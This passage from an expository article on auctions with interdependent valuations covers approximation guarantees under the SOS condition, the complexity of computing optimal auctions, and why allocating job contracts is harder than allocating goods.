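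The first of the two examples satisfies SOS, so no auction can guarantee more than half. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (Loiseau, Mauras and Xu, 2026) confirms that the best guarantee in general is still known only to lie between 30.2% and 50%. It is exactly 50% when there are two bidders or when each signal has only two possible values. *Auctions with Interdependence and SOS* (2021) covers the second case.

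All of these rules require the seller to know the valuation functions. *Constant Approximation for Private Interdependent Valuations* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) proved that a constant share is still possible under SOS when each bidder's function is private. *Private Interdependent Valuations* (2024) raised that share to 20%.

The lottery also works for several goods, even when a bidder's signal contains a separate number for each bundle. Full efficiency is generically impossible with such signals, but Eden and colleagues guarantee a quarter of first-best welfare if each bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of two parts, one that depends on its own signal and one that depends on the others' signals and satisfies SOS. The seller runs a VCG auction among the candidates using the estimated values, then adds to each bundle's price the amount that the ignored signals add to the winner's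 value. The winner's own report cannot affect this amount.

### Finding the best auction

These guarantees describe the worst case, and a designer who knows the valuation functions might find a better auction for particular bidders. Loiseau and colleagues study how hard it is to compute one. With lotteries, the best auction can be found by solving a linear programme in time polynomial in the size of the table of values. Without lotteries, the problem is NP-hard with as few as four bidders. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find an auction that guarantees any fixed share, even when a fully efficient auction exists. The problem is easy with two bidders, or when each signal has two possible values.

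The table may be too large to use. With 20 bidders and three possible signals each, it has about 3.5 billion rows. A designer who wants only the outcome for the reported signals may still have to read a fixed fraction of the table, because each outcome must be consistent with many others for bidders to report honestly. The two rules that Lu and colleagues combine need only a few hundred values for 20 bidders, which is a practical reason to accept their lower guarantee.

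Contracts for a job are harder to allocate well than goods. Suppose Alice can renovate a house for 1 if it is sound and 100 if it is not. Bob plans to rebuild it for about 10 in either case, very slightly less if it is sound, and only Bob knows its condition. Alice should get the job if the house is sound, and Bob if it is not. But Bob will report the condition honestly only if he gets the job at least as often when the house is sound, because his cost is lower then. The best rule is again to toss a coin, but the average cost for a sound house is then 5.5 times the lowest possible cost, and this ratio grows without limit as the costs move further apart. Choosing the right bidder half of the time secures half of the value of a good, but for a job there is no limit on how much the wrong choice can cost.
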